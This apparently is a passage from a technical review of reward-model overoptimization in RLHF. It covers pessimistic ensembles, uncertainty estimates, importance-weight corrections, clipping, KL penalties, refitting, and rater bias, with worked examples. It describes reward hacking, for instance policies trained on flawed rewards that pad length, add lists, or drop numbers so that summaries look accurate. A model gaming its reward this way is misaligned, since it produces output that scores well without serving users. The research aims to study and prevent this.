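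They also used the reward models to train policies with GRPO and had another language model judge the safety of the results. On HarmBench, a safety benchmark, a 7-billion-parameter policy scored 0.93 when trained with ImplicitRM and 0.84 with the simple approach. Because the users were simulated, these results don't show whether the method can separate liking from acting in real logs. A developer could check by asking a random sample of users whether they liked the response.

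## What do uncertainty-aware methods do about reward errors?

The corrections described so far measure the reward model's errors, so they need labels on the kinds of response the policy gives. Uncertainty-aware methods instead estimate how far off each score might be and lower the reward of responses with doubtful scores. Researchers call this strategy pessimism.

Suppose the developer knows a bound $u(x,y)$ on the size of every reward error. Plug-in training uses the score $r_\phi$, while pessimistic training uses $r_\phi - u$, the lowest reward that the bound allows. On the true penalized objective $J_\beta$, the loss compared with the ideal policy is at most

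$$\text{plug-in: } \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ideal}}}[u] + \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[u], \qquad \text{pessimistic: } 2\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ideal}}}[u].$$

The second bound holds because the lowered reward never exceeds the true reward, so the trained policy's true value is at least its lowered value. Training selects the policy with the highest lowered value, so the ideal policy's lowered value is no higher. For the ideal policy, the lowered reward is at most $2u$ below the true reward on each response.

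The term $\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[u]$ is a problem in plug-in training because optimization moves the policy towards overrated responses, where $u$ tends to be large. The pessimistic bound doesn't contain this term and depends only on how well the developer knows the rewards of the responses that a good policy would give. In practice $u$ has to be estimated, and the guarantee fails if the estimate is too small.

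### Estimating the uncertainty

The most common uncertainty estimate comes from an ensemble. The developer trains several reward models on the same labels with different random seeds and measures how much their scores differ. The models tend to agree where the labels determine the score and may generalize differently elsewhere.

Adding a constant to a reward model's scores doesn't change how well they fit the preference labels, so scores from different models need a common zero point before they can be compared. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) provides one by adding a small penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each training pair, which pulls the scores towards zero.

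Ensembles take a lot of compute because every model has to score every new response during policy training. Developers can save memory by sharing one language model and duplicating only a small part of it. In *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024), three output layers on a single 1.3-billion-parameter model led to about the same gold reward as three separate models. Other methods train several LoRA adapters, which are small sets of add-on weights, or use dropout to switch off random parts of one model and measure how much the score changes.

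A Bayesian last layer needs only one model. It treats the reward as $\theta^\top z$, where $z$ is the list of numbers by which the language model represents a prompt and response, and it treats only the weights $\theta$ as uncertain. The standard deviation of the score is then approximately

$$u(x,y) = \sqrt{z^\top H^{-1} z}, \qquad H = \lambda I + \sum_{D} w\,(z_w - z_l)(z_w - z_l)^\top.$$

The sum runs over the labelled pairs, with $z_w$ for the chosen response and $z_l$ for the rejected one. The factor $w$ is largest for pairs that the model scores about equally, and the constant $\lambda$ reflects how uncertain the weights were before training. If $z$ has two features and $H$ is diagonal with entries 10,000 and 4, one unit of the first feature contributes an uncertainty of 0.01 and one unit of the second contributes 0.5.

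The estimated uncertainty about a feature's effect is small if the labelled pairs often differ in that feature. Most pairs differ in length, so this uncertainty will be small for length. If labellers are biased towards long answers, the estimated effect of length will still be wrong.

A quantile reward model predicts the spread of ratings directly. To learn the level that 90% of ratings fall below, the model is penalized nine times as much for a prediction that is one point too low as for one that is one point too high. Conformal prediction then uses held-out ratings to adjust the predicted intervals until they contain a chosen share of those ratings, such as 90%. The method needs numerical ratings instead of comparisons. The intervals also include disagreement among raters, so they can be wide even when the model predicts the average rating accurately.

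*RewardUQ* (2026) compares four of these estimates: 20 small output networks on a shared language model, eight LoRA adapters, dropout, and a Bayesian last layer. The reward models were trained on three preference datasets of 62,000 to 273,000 pairs and tested on RewardBench, a standard benchmark. Each method produced an interval around every score, and a prediction counted as confident if the intervals of the two responses didn't overlap. The main metric gives credit for confident correct predictions and penalizes confident wrong ones.

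The Bayesian last layer scored highest in most settings but lost to the small networks on the UltraFeedback dataset. The starting model mattered more than the method. Methods that leave the language model unchanged did much better when that model had already been trained as a reward model on 26 million pairs, whereas most earlier studies started from a general-purpose model. Larger models brought diminishing returns, which the paper attributes to overconfidence.

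*RewardUQ* leaves out policy training by design, so it can't show which uncertainty estimate best prevents overoptimization. Policy optimization searches for high-scoring responses, and an estimate that works on a fixed benchmark may fail on the responses this search finds.

### Rules for lowering the reward

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested three ways to combine the scores $R_1,\dots,R_K$ of an ensemble:

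$$\text{mean: } \hat\mu, \qquad \text{worst case: } \min_i R_i, \qquad \text{variance penalty: } \hat\mu - \lambda\hat\sigma^2.$$

Here $\hat\mu$ and $\hat\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of the scores, and the developer chooses $\lambda$. The mean isn't pessimistic, because one model that badly overrates a response still raises the response's reward. The worst case protects against this as long as at least one model doesn't overrate the response.

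Hahami and colleagues show that all three rules follow from one formula. They treat the reward of a response as a random quantity with distribution $p$, which for an ensemble gives each model's score equal probability. An imaginary adversary then replaces $p$ with another distribution $Q$ to make the expected reward as low as possible, but pays for moving away from $p$:

$$\tilde r = \min_Q \big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[r] + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,p)\big\}.$$

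To solve this, define $Q^*(r) = p(r)\,e^{-r/\beta}/\mathbb{E}_p[e^{-r/\beta}]$, which shifts probability towards low rewards. Taking logarithms gives an expression for $r$, and substituting it into the objective gives

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[r] + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,p) = \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,Q^*) - \beta\log \mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big].$$

Only the first term on the right depends on $Q$, and it is zero when $Q = Q^*$. The effective reward is therefore

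$$\tilde r = -\beta\log \mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big].$$

When $\beta$ is very large, moving away from $p$ costs too much, and the formula returns the mean. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the adversary can put all the probability on the lowest score, and the formula returns the worst case. In between, it expands as

$$\tilde r = \mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta} + \frac{\kappa_3}{6\beta^2} - \cdots,$$

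where $\kappa_3$ measures how lopsided the distribution is. For a normal distribution every term after the second is zero, which leaves the variance penalty with $\lambda = 1/(2\beta)$.

Suppose five models score a response 2, 2, 2, 2 and −1. The mean is 1.4, the minimum is −1, and the variance is 1.8.

| $\beta$ | Exact formula | Variance penalty with $\lambda = 1/(2\beta)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.32 | 1.31 |
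| 2 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | −0.20 | −0.40 |
| 0.1 | −0.84 | −7.60 |

If all five models wrongly score the response 2, the variance is zero and every rule returns 2.

With $\beta = 0.5$, using the mean score multiplies the policy's unnormalized probability for the response by 16, while the exact formula multiplies it by 0.67. Each model on its own would multiply it by $e^{R_i/\beta}$. The mean score gives the geometric mean of these factors, while the exact formula gives their harmonic mean, which a single very low factor can pull down almost by itself.

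For small ensembles, Hahami and colleagues recommend the variance penalty over the exact formula, because the exact formula depends heavily on the lowest score and is too high on average with few models. But with five models, the estimated variance has a typical error of about 71%. At small $\beta$, the variance penalty can also push the reward far below every model's score, as in the last row of the table.

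Coste and colleagues used a much milder penalty than the formula gives. In one experiment, $\lambda$ was 0.1 and the KL coefficient was 0.01, for which the formula gives $\lambda = 50$. Hahami and colleagues suggest that a freely chosen $\lambda$ may compensate for poorly calibrated uncertainty. They also point out that the KL coefficient and the adversary's cost have different roles and need not be equal. Their paper is purely theoretical, so it doesn't show whether their choice of $\lambda$ would improve a trained policy.

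The formula also depends on choosing to guard against the worst case. A Bayesian derivation in the same paper averages over the uncertainty instead and gives $\beta\log\mathbb{E}_p[e^{r/\beta}]$, which raises the reward of uncertain responses. In the example with $\beta = 0.5$, the result is 1.89.

### What ensembles fix and what they miss

Coste and colleagues ran the first systematic test of ensembles against overoptimization in language models. They followed the design of Gao and colleagues, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model and a 1.4-billion-parameter policy. Each ensemble had five reward models that differed only in their random seeds, and most ensembles used models with 44 million parameters. In half the experiments, they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among people.

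With best-of-$n$ sampling, the ensembles raised the final gold score by about 30% over a single reward model with clean labels, and by up to about 75% with noisy ones. When the labels were noisy, averaging the ensemble's rewards still led to overoptimization, but taking the lowest reward or penalizing variance did not, even with 12,500 responses per prompt. With PPO, these two pessimistic rules reduced overoptimization, and adding a KL penalty of 0.01 prevented it. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final score.

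In the same experiment, the variance penalty kept the policy from moving as far towards responses on which the reward models disagreed. When the policy trained on the average score with noisy labels, the variance among the five models grew to about 2.5 times its original size. With the penalty, it grew by only about 20%.

Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion with human preference data. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each into five reward models per task, giving 25 per task and size. The 25 models had nearly the same accuracy on held-out pairs. But when each picked the best of 16 responses, two models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time on both summaries and dialogue.

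Ensembles of reward models picked better summaries when their members had different pretraining. Each ensemble picked summaries by best-of-$n$ sampling, and a larger reward model judged them against the starting policy's summaries. At the largest size tested, 3 billion parameters per model, the picks won 90% of the time when the five models had different pretraining and 87% when they shared it. Single models' picks won 85% of the time on average. The rule for combining the models' scores made little difference, and the mean usually did as well as any other.

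Ensembles didn't prevent errors that all their members shared. After training for helpfulness, about half of the policy's answers contained lists, compared with about 8% of both the chosen and the rejected answers in the preference data. Summaries roughly doubled in length. When the reward was factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which gave them fewer chances to be wrong. In each case, training on the ensemble changed the policy in the same direction as training on its individual members. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles estimate uncertainty well for close decisions but underestimate it far from the training data, where all the models can extrapolate in the same wrong way.

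One likely reason for the difference between the two studies is the source of the labels. In Coste and colleagues' experiment, the gold model supplied both the labels and the final scores, so the labels contained random errors but no systematic bias. Human labels can contain biases that every reward model learns.

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) prove in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* that as the number of independently trained reward models $n$ grows, the true reward of a policy trained on their average approaches that of a policy trained on the models' expected score. The gap shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$. The limiting policy is ideal if the expected score equals the true reward, but if the models share a bias, the policy inherits it however many models the developer adds. For example, if half of the error variance is common to all the models, averaging five of them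 removes 40% of the total variance, and averaging infinitely many removes only 50%.

### Pessimism about a whole policy

The three ensemble rules lower the reward of each response separately. This can be too cautious, because errors on different responses can cancel out in the policy's average reward. Suppose a policy gives two responses equally often, and a feature whose effect is uncertain has the value +1 in one and −1 in the other. Penalizing each response separately lowers both rewards, even though a wrong weight for this feature would make the model overrate one response by as much as it underrates the other, leaving the average unchanged.

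Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Reward Overoptimization via Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, use this in a method called adversarial policy optimization (AdvPO). It considers every set of last-layer weights within a confidence region around the fitted ones and trains the policy against the worst set. To keep the method from becoming too cautious, they measure the policy's reward relative to a set of acceptable responses, such as ones written by people. Let $g$ be the difference between the average embedding $z$ of the policy's responses and that of the acceptable ones. The worst weights then lower the policy's advantage by

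$$b\,\sqrt{g^\top M^{-1} g}.$$

The matrix $M$ is the sum of $zz^\top$ over all the labelled responses, plus a small constant, and $b$ sets the size of the confidence region. Because the penalty depends on an average embedding, opposite uncertainties cancel. If the policy shifts towards one of the two responses in the example, the uncertainties no longer cancel and the penalty grows. Zhang and colleagues' justification for the confidence region assumes an infinitely wide neural network, so the region is only a guide for a real model.

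The first test used a 13-billion-parameter gold model to check the uncertainty estimate. As PPO overoptimized a 7-billion-parameter reward model, the estimated uncertainty rose along with the gap between the reward model's scores and the gold model's. An ensemble of three 7-billion-parameter models tracked the gap about as well. An ensemble of three 3-billion-parameter models did worse, and on summaries its uncertainty was negatively correlated with the gap.

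They then trained on human preferences and had GPT-4 and human judges compare the resulting policies. The table shows how often AdvPO's responses won and lost; the rest were ties.

| Opponent | Dialogue, won / lost | Summaries, won / lost |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 31% / 20% | 75% / 18% |
| PPO with the acceptable responses | 36% / 25% | 55% / 39% |
| PPO with a penalty from three 7B models | 29% / 22% | 60% / 33% |
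| AdvPO without the acceptable responses | 37% / 31% | 74% / 17% |

The second row best isolates the effect of uncertainty, because both methods use the acceptable responses. AdvPO's lead over PPO on summaries shrinks from 57 points to 16 there, so much of the gain seems to come from those responses. The percentages look like counts out of 200 for dialogue and 100 for summaries. If so, neither lead in that row is statistically significant by itself, but together they are decent evidence of a benefit.

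### Giving uncertain scores less weight in GRPO

Pessimism lowers a doubtful reward. Pan and colleagues instead reduce its influence on training. Their method, uncertainty-aware reward modeling (UARM), uses a quantile reward model whose median serves as the score. Conformal prediction on held-out ratings sets the width of an interval around that score, and the method converts the width into a noise variance $\sigma_i^2$ for each response. It then subtracts the group's average noise variance from the variance of its scores to estimate the variance of the real differences in quality, $\sigma_s^2$. The advantage becomes

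$$\tilde A_i = \frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2+\sigma_i^2}\cdot\frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma_s},$$

where $\mu$ is the group's mean score. The first factor is close to 1 for a reliable score and close to 0 for a very uncertain one.

In the example of the brief tip, ordinary GRPO gave the long answer an advantage of +1.66 and the good answer −0.15. If the noise has a standard deviation of 10 for the long answer and 1 for the other three, the long answer's advantage falls to +0.40, but the good answer's becomes −0.22. Training would still discourage the good answer, and slightly more than before, because the method keeps the ordinary mean, which the long answer has pulled up. Giving uncertain scores less weight in the mean would help.

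The conversion from width to noise also seems to give twice the actual standard deviation. It divides the full width of a 90% interval by 1.645, but for a normal distribution that width is 3.29 standard deviations.

Pan and colleagues tested how well the uncertainty estimate picks out reliable scores. They kept the half of the test responses with the lowest estimated uncertainty and measured the squared error of the predicted ratings. On the UltraFeedback dataset, the error was 0.383 with UARM, 0.403 with the best competing method, and 1.481 for a random half scored without an uncertainty estimate. On a dataset of safety ratings, the error was 0.013 with UARM and 0.042 with the best competing method.

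These results concern prediction on fixed datasets. In the paper's abstract, the authors credit the method with reducing reward hacking, but they don't train a policy in their experiments and leave that test to future work. They also acknowledge that the intervals may become unreliable as the policy moves away from the calibration data.

### Pessimism compared with orthogonal correction

The three-response example, with true rewards of 1, 0 and 0 and $\beta = 0.5$, shows where the two approaches differ. The table gives the trained policy's true value for three ensembles of five models, compared with 0.79 for the ideal policy. The last column assumes unlimited labels and exact reference probabilities.

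| Ensemble scores | Mean | Exact pessimistic formula | Mean with orthogonal correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third response scored 2, 2, 2, 2, −0.5; others correct | 0.26 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Third response scored 1.5 by all five; others correct | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.79 |
| First response scored 2, 2, 1, 0, 0; others correct | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.79 |

In the first row, pessimism recovers most of the lost value because one model scores differently from the rest. In the second, the models share the error, so pessimism does nothing. In the third, the average score is right, but pessimism makes the best response look worse, and the policy loses almost a third of its value. The orthogonal correction succeeds in all three cases because the labels show the average error whether or not the models agree.

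Pessimism also gives little protection against small errors. If the scores for a response have a standard deviation of 0.1, the variance penalty with $\beta = 0.5$ is only 0.01, a tenth of a typical error. Halving the standard deviation halves the typical error but cuts the penalty to a quarter. Orthogonal correction, by contrast, works best when errors are small.

One practical advantage of pessimism is that it needs no importance weights, so the developer doesn't have to know or estimate the reference policy's probabilities, and it avoids the noise that large weights create. Another is that it can lower the reward of a response unlike anything in the labelled data, for which the correction has no residuals to use. This works only if the uncertainty estimate is higher for such responses, and Eisenstein and colleagues' results show that an ensemble's estimate may not be.

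The published experiments don't show whether pessimism or an orthogonal correction works better with the same labels. Coste et al., Eisenstein et al., and Zhang et al. compare pessimistic training with ordinary reward models or with other uncertainty methods, while Xu et al. compare DRPO with PPO and variants of DPO. None of these four studies compares the two approaches with each other or combines them.

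Label-based correction and uncertainty penalties would be straightforward to combine. The developer could correct a policy's estimated value with labels, then subtract a multiple of the correction's standard error, which grows with the importance weights. The correction would account for errors that the reward models share, and the penalty would discourage policies that depend on rarely labelled responses. The developer could also use an ensemble to choose which responses people label, selecting responses more often when the reward models disagree, as long as the labels were weighted to account for the uneven selection.

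## What happens when the policy moves away from the labelled data?

Orthogonal correction measures reward errors on labelled responses, which usually come from the reference policy. It therefore needs coverage, meaning that every response the policy may give must appear often enough in the labelled data. For DRPO, Xu and colleagues express this by requiring the importance weight $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ to stay below some constant for every response.

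Policy optimization strains this assumption more than any other. A developer can record the reference probabilities and set aside labels for the correction before training, and training won't undo either step. But training keeps raising the probability of high-scoring responses, including some that the reference policy almost never gives. The weights are usually finite, because a language model usually gives every text some positive probability, but a response with a probability of one in a billion under the reference policy will almost certainly be missing from 100,000 labelled responses.

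### A rare response with a high score

Suppose the reference policy gives three responses with probabilities 0.4995, 0.4995 and 0.001. Their true rewards are 1, 0 and 0, but the reward model scores them 1, 0 and 5. With $\beta=0.5$, the trained policy gives the third response 84% of the time. The trained policy's expected true reward is 0.14, compared with 0.50 for the reference policy and 0.88 for the ideal policy.

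The third response has an importance weight of about 840. On average, 1,000 labelled responses include one example of it. Even if the labels contain no noise, the corrected estimate of the policy's value depends on how many examples the dataset happens to include:

| Examples of the third response | Chance | Corrected estimate (true value 0.14) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 4.34 |
| 1 | 37% | 0.14 |
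| 2 | 18% | −4.06 |
| 3 or more | 8% | −8.26 or lower |

The estimate is unbiased, but its standard error is 4.2. Reducing that to 0.1 would take about 1.8 million labels.

Training on the corrected value leads to the same bad policy as plug-in training if the dataset has no example of the third response. A single example lowers that response's effective reward to its true value of 0, which brings the policy close to the ideal one.

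With only three possible responses, more labels soon solve the problem. The chance that 10,000 labels include no example of the third response is less than one in 20,000. But if the third response is replaced by a group of 1,000 responses, each with a probability of one in a million and a score of 5, the 10,000 labels would include about ten of them. This is enough for a rough estimate of a fixed policy's value, with a standard error of 1.3. But if the policy can treat each response separately, training on the corrected value makes it avoid those ten and favour the other 990, so it still gives a response from the group 84% of the time.

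### How the weights grow with length

A response's importance weight is the product of the probability ratios of its tokens:

$$w(x,y) = \prod_{t=1}^{H}\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})}.$$

If the ratios are independent, as Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) show in *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization*, the variance of the weight is

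$$\operatorname{Var}(w) = \prod_{t=1}^{H}(1+\chi_t^2) - 1,$$

where $\chi_t^2$ measures how far the policy's probabilities for token $t$ are from the reference policy's. Shifting a choice between two tokens from 50–50 to 55–45 gives $\chi_t^2=0.01$. The table shows what happens if the policy makes a shift of this size at every token. The last column uses a common rule of thumb that divides the number of labels by $1+\operatorname{Var}(w)$.

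| Response length | Variance of the weight | Effective number of labels out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 1.7 | 3,700 |
| 500 tokens | 144 | 69 |
| 1,000 tokens | 21,000 | less than 1 |

The average weight is always 1, but at 1,000 tokens the median weight is about 0.007. A few enormous weights raise the average to 1, and most datasets contain none of them.

A modest KL divergence can hide this problem. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) points out that the variance depends on the average ratio under the trained policy, whereas the KL divergence is the average of the ratio's logarithm. In this example, the KL divergence is only 5 at 1,000 tokens.

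PPO and GRPO also use importance weights, because they often take several training steps on responses from a slightly older version of the policy. They weight each token by its own ratio and ignore the earlier tokens, which keeps the variance low but biases the gradient. Zhang and colleagues instead multiply the ratios up to the current token and leave out the later ones. The resulting gradient is unbiased if a token's advantage depends only on the text so far. Their algorithm bases every token's advantage on the whole response, so that guarantee doesn't apply, but it had the best average results on mathematics problems at both model sizes they tried. The later ratios can't be left out when correcting a reward model, because a human label rates the whole response.

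### What clipping does

Clipping sets an upper limit $C$ on the weights. If the developer knows the reference probabilities exactly, the corrected estimate then has a bias of

$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_y \big(\pi(y\mid x) - C\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)_+\,d(x,y)\Big],$$

where $d$ is the reward error and $(u)_+$ is $u$ if positive and 0 otherwise. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) analyses the bias of clipped policy gradients in a similar way.

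In the rare-response example, clipping at the DRPO limit of 2.5 reduces the standard error from 4.2 to about 0.01. But it also removes almost all of the correction, so the estimate averages 4.33 when the true value is 0.14.

*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* describes the bias from clipping as controlled, because the developer chooses the limit. *Overlap-weighted orthogonal meta-learner for treatment effect estimation over time* (Hess, Frauen and colleagues, 2025) calls it uncontrollable, because finding the right limit would require unobserved outcomes. The descriptions differ because, in the formula, the developer can calculate how much of the policy's probability the limit excludes, but not the reward errors on the excluded responses, few or none of which have labels. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that clipping only partly solves DRPO's problem and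 that high variance may remain when the trained policy is far from the reference policy.

Longer responses also exceed a fixed limit more often, because the logarithm of the weight typically varies in proportion to the square root of the length. *Clip Your Sequences Fairly* (2025) finds that this distorts the training objective. It widens the allowed range in proportion to that square root, which improved results on three mathematics benchmarks. If a reward model overrates long answers, a fixed limit would weaken the correction most where the errors are largest. But widening the range for long responses also brings back some of the variance that clipping removed.

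### What the KL penalty costs

The KL penalty lowers the weights during training, and a larger $\beta$ lowers them further. The table shows the rare-response example under three penalties. The standard error is for the corrected estimate with 1,000 noiseless labels.

| $\beta$ | Weight of the third response | Standard error | True value, trained policy | True value, ideal policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
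| 0.5 | 840 | 4.20 | 0.14 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 74 | 0.37 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 9 | 0.05 | 0.62 | 0.62 |

At $\beta=2$ the correction is precise but has little left to correct, and even a perfect reward model would reach only 0.62. Without a better reward model, $\beta=1$ is the best of the three values.

Theorists use the KL penalty to justify a weaker coverage condition. *KL-Regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) distinguishes global coverage, which applies to every policy, from local coverage, which applies only to policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference policy and so is never harder to satisfy.

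*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) proves that RLHF with a KL penalty can work with partial coverage if the reward model's scores are bounded. The optimal policy's penalty can't be larger than its gain in score, so bounded scores limit how far the policy can move. If the score of one unlabelled response could grow without limit, the policy would eventually give that response almost every time. The guarantee doesn't extend to methods like DPO, whose loss involves only the labelled responses and doesn't directly limit the others.

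Developers commonly clip or normalize scores anyway. If the developer in the example caps scores at 2 and keeps $\beta=0.5$, the policy gives the third response only 1.3% of the time and has a true value of 0.87. The cap sacrifices much less true value than a strong KL penalty does. It works here because the wrong score is far above any true reward, and it would help less if some good responses really deserved a 5.

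### Refitting the reward model to the current policy

A reward model with limited capacity has to compromise between different kinds of response, and ordinary training chooses the compromise that best fits the reference policy's responses. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, refit it during training to suit the current policy, without collecting new labels. Their method, OCRM, works as follows:

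1. Fit a reward model to labelled pairs from the reference policy, and train the policy on it with PPO.
2. Weight each labelled pair by how much more likely the current policy is to produce it, which is the product of the two responses' importance weights.
3. Refit the reward model on the weighted pairs.
4. Continue training the policy on the new reward model, with the KL penalty now measuring distance from the current policy instead of the original one. Reset the value network, which PPO uses to predict rewards.
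5. Repeat from step 2.

Their error bound for the refitted reward model shrinks to zero with unlimited labels but is proportional to the largest pair weight. In the rare-response example, a pair of two third responses would have a weight of about 700,000. In their language model experiments, Ackermann and colleagues therefore flatten the weights using

$$\left(\frac{w}{0.9+0.1\,w}\right)^{0.001}.$$

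This formula raises a pair's weight by at most 0.23%, and a pair that has become a million times less likely keeps 98.6% of its weight.

Even so, the results are good. An 8-billion-parameter reward model supplied the labels and judged the policies' responses against the reference responses in each dataset. The table shows win rates for summaries with three rounds of OCRM.

| Policy | PPO or GRPO | OCRM |
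|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 63% | 74% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 81% | 90% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 47% | 75% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 65% | 80% |

The gains on chatbot instructions were only about 3 points. The smallest policy's win rate rose from 57% to 70% when GPT-4.1 nano supplied the labels and judged the summaries. OCRM took 19% longer than PPO. Only the first row of the table averages several random seeds.

The importance weights probably don't explain much of this improvement. In a separate test with one seed, PPO won 59.6% of comparisons. Moving the KL reference while keeping the original reward model raised this to 67.5%. The full method reached 68.6% with two rounds and 71.7% with three. Using an exponent 30 times as large, which makes the weights matter more, gave a slightly lower win rate (72% instead of 74%). The reported ablations also don't include refitting with equal weights, which might help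 simply because the new reward model's random errors differ from those of the first.

The best evidence for the weighting itself comes from a toy problem with two-dimensional actions, where the weights were not flattened. The first reward model became inaccurate as the policy moved, while the refitted models were accurate near the current policy, and the policy trained on them ended up close to the best action.

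Moving the KL reference can reduce coverage, because the policy can end up much further from the labelled data than it would after one round with the same $\beta$. If training reached the optimum in each round and the reward model didn't change, two rounds would give the same policy as one round with half the $\beta$. Reweighting also can't add information about responses missing from the data, so it wouldn't help with the 37% of datasets that contain no example of the rare response.

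### Collecting labels on the new responses

Fresh labels provide that information. If the developer in the rare-response example collects 100 labels on the trained policy's own responses, about 84 will be on the third response. The average residual then corrects the policy's estimated value without any weights, with a standard error of 0.18. Reaching the same standard error would take about 500,000 labels on the reference policy's responses.

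The developer can also keep using the old labels. If a share $s$ of the combined labels comes from the current policy and the rest from the reference policy, the importance weight becomes

$$\frac{\pi}{s\,\pi + (1-s)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}} \le \frac1s.$$

If 10% of the labels are fresh, every weight is therefore at most 10, without clipping. OCRM's formula has the same fraction inside the brackets, with $s=0.1$, but OCRM has no fresh labels, so the fraction introduces bias.

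The benefit lasts only while the policy stays near the responses that people labelled. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) recommends collecting labels throughout training, because intermediate policies usually cover the best policy's responses much better than the original dataset does. Wolf and colleagues did this by labelling new response pairs for 1,000 prompts in each round and retraining the reward model from the same starting point, which reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it.

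Human labels are expensive, so developers need to choose when to collect them. They can calculate the importance weights between the current policy and the one whose responses were last labelled without any new labels. Once a few responses account for most of the total weight, the old labels provide little information about the current policy, and developers should collect more.

### Orthogonal methods for sequences of decisions

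Doctors who adjust a treatment over time face a similar problem. The probability that a patient received a given sequence of treatments is the product of the probabilities at each step, so it shrinks exponentially with the length of the sequence. Hess and colleagues estimate the difference between two treatment sequences with an orthogonal loss that gives more weight to patients who were reasonably likely to receive either one. They tested it on records of intensive-care patients with simulated treatments and outcomes. The table shows the average error at three prediction horizons.

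| Horizon | Plug-in | Doubly robust | Overlap-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 1.57 | 0.17 |

The doubly robust method was three times as accurate as the plug-in method at the shortest horizon but only about a quarter as accurate at the longest. Its results at the longest horizon varied widely over five runs, so the exact ratio there is uncertain. The drop in accuracy still suggests that in RLHF, where a response may involve hundreds of token choices, a correction can add more error than it removes when coverage is poor.

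Overlap weighting avoids extreme weights by focusing on cases the data cover well. The theory still assumes that every treatment has some chance of being used at every step. In RLHF, the method would be most accurate for responses the reference policy often gives, but the trained policy may mostly give other responses.

Javurek, Melnychuk and colleagues (2025), in *An Orthogonal Learner for Individualized Outcomes in Markov Decision Processes*, estimate the total future reward of taking an action in a given state, with an error that depends on products of the errors in the nuisance estimates. To avoid multiplying ratios over a long sequence, they compare how often the old and new policies visit each state. This helps when different sequences lead to the same state, as when a taxi reaches the same street by two routes. The method requires that the next state depend only on the current state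 and action, and that the old policy sometimes take every action the new one might.

The estimates were more accurate than the alternatives in most tests on Taxi and Frozen Lake, two small grid games, especially when the policies overlapped little. But in text generation, the state usually consists of the prompt and every token so far. Two different responses never reach the same state, so the ratio of state visits is the product of the token ratios again. A developer would need a shorter summary of the text that still contains everything relevant to the reward to benefit from the method.

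## Which reward errors does the correction leave in place?

The correction can fail even after a developer has solved the coverage problem by collecting plenty of labels on the kinds of response the policy gives. The labels may be wrong on average, the estimated reference probabilities may be poor, or the policy may be as hard to estimate as the reward.

### Errors that raters share

The correction compares the reward model with human labels, so it can't detect an error that the labels contain too. If the labels on a response average $r^*(x,y)+b(x,y)$ instead of $r^*(x,y)$, then even with unlimited labels and exact weights the corrected estimate approaches

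$$V(\pi) + \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[b(x,y)\big].$$

In the three-response example, suppose raters overrate the third response by 0.6 on average. The correction lowers its reward from 1.5 to 0.6. Training on the corrected reward with $\beta=0.5$ gives a policy with a true value of 0.63, compared with 0.26 for plug-in training and 0.79 for the ideal policy. But the developer would estimate the trained policy's value as 0.80, and more labels from the same raters wouldn't reveal the difference.

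Most research on shared bias concerns the content of a response, such as its length or its agreement with the user, but Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that sustained stress or distressing material could change raters' mood and attention, and so change which responses they prefer. If a fraction $f$ of the labels come from raters in such a state, and their rate of choosing a certain kind of response is higher by $\delta$, the overall rate rises by $f\delta$. The rise from 50% to 53% in their earlier example corresponds to $f=20\%$ and $\delta=15$ points. Collecting more labels under the same conditions doesn't reduce this rise.

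Raters who share an employer and a schedule may also make similar errors, which leaves the average bias unchanged but makes the labels less informative. Under a standard survey formula, 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide only as much information as 48 independent raters. The standard error of a preference share near 50% is then 7.2 points instead of 1.6, so a confidence interval that treats the labels as independent would be far too narrow.

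Very little of this rests on measurements of preference raters. Researchers and journalists have documented psychological strain among people who moderate content or label harmful material. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also cite an analysis of existing preference data in which raters were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's views, but that bias need not depend on the rater's condition. Nobody has shown that strain changes preference labels, and the values of $f$, $\delta$ and the correlation are illustrative.

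More specifically, they hypothesize that strained raters favour immediate, unconditional emotional validation. They have designed but not yet run a pilot study that would compare three training stages of Tulu 3, an open language model, on 200 prompts to check whether their measures of validating language are reliable. The pilot can't test how strain affects people, because GPT-4o supplied the preference ratings for the newly generated comparisons in that model's training. They note that a direct test, which would vary raters' working conditions and compare the resulting labels, would need ethical review.

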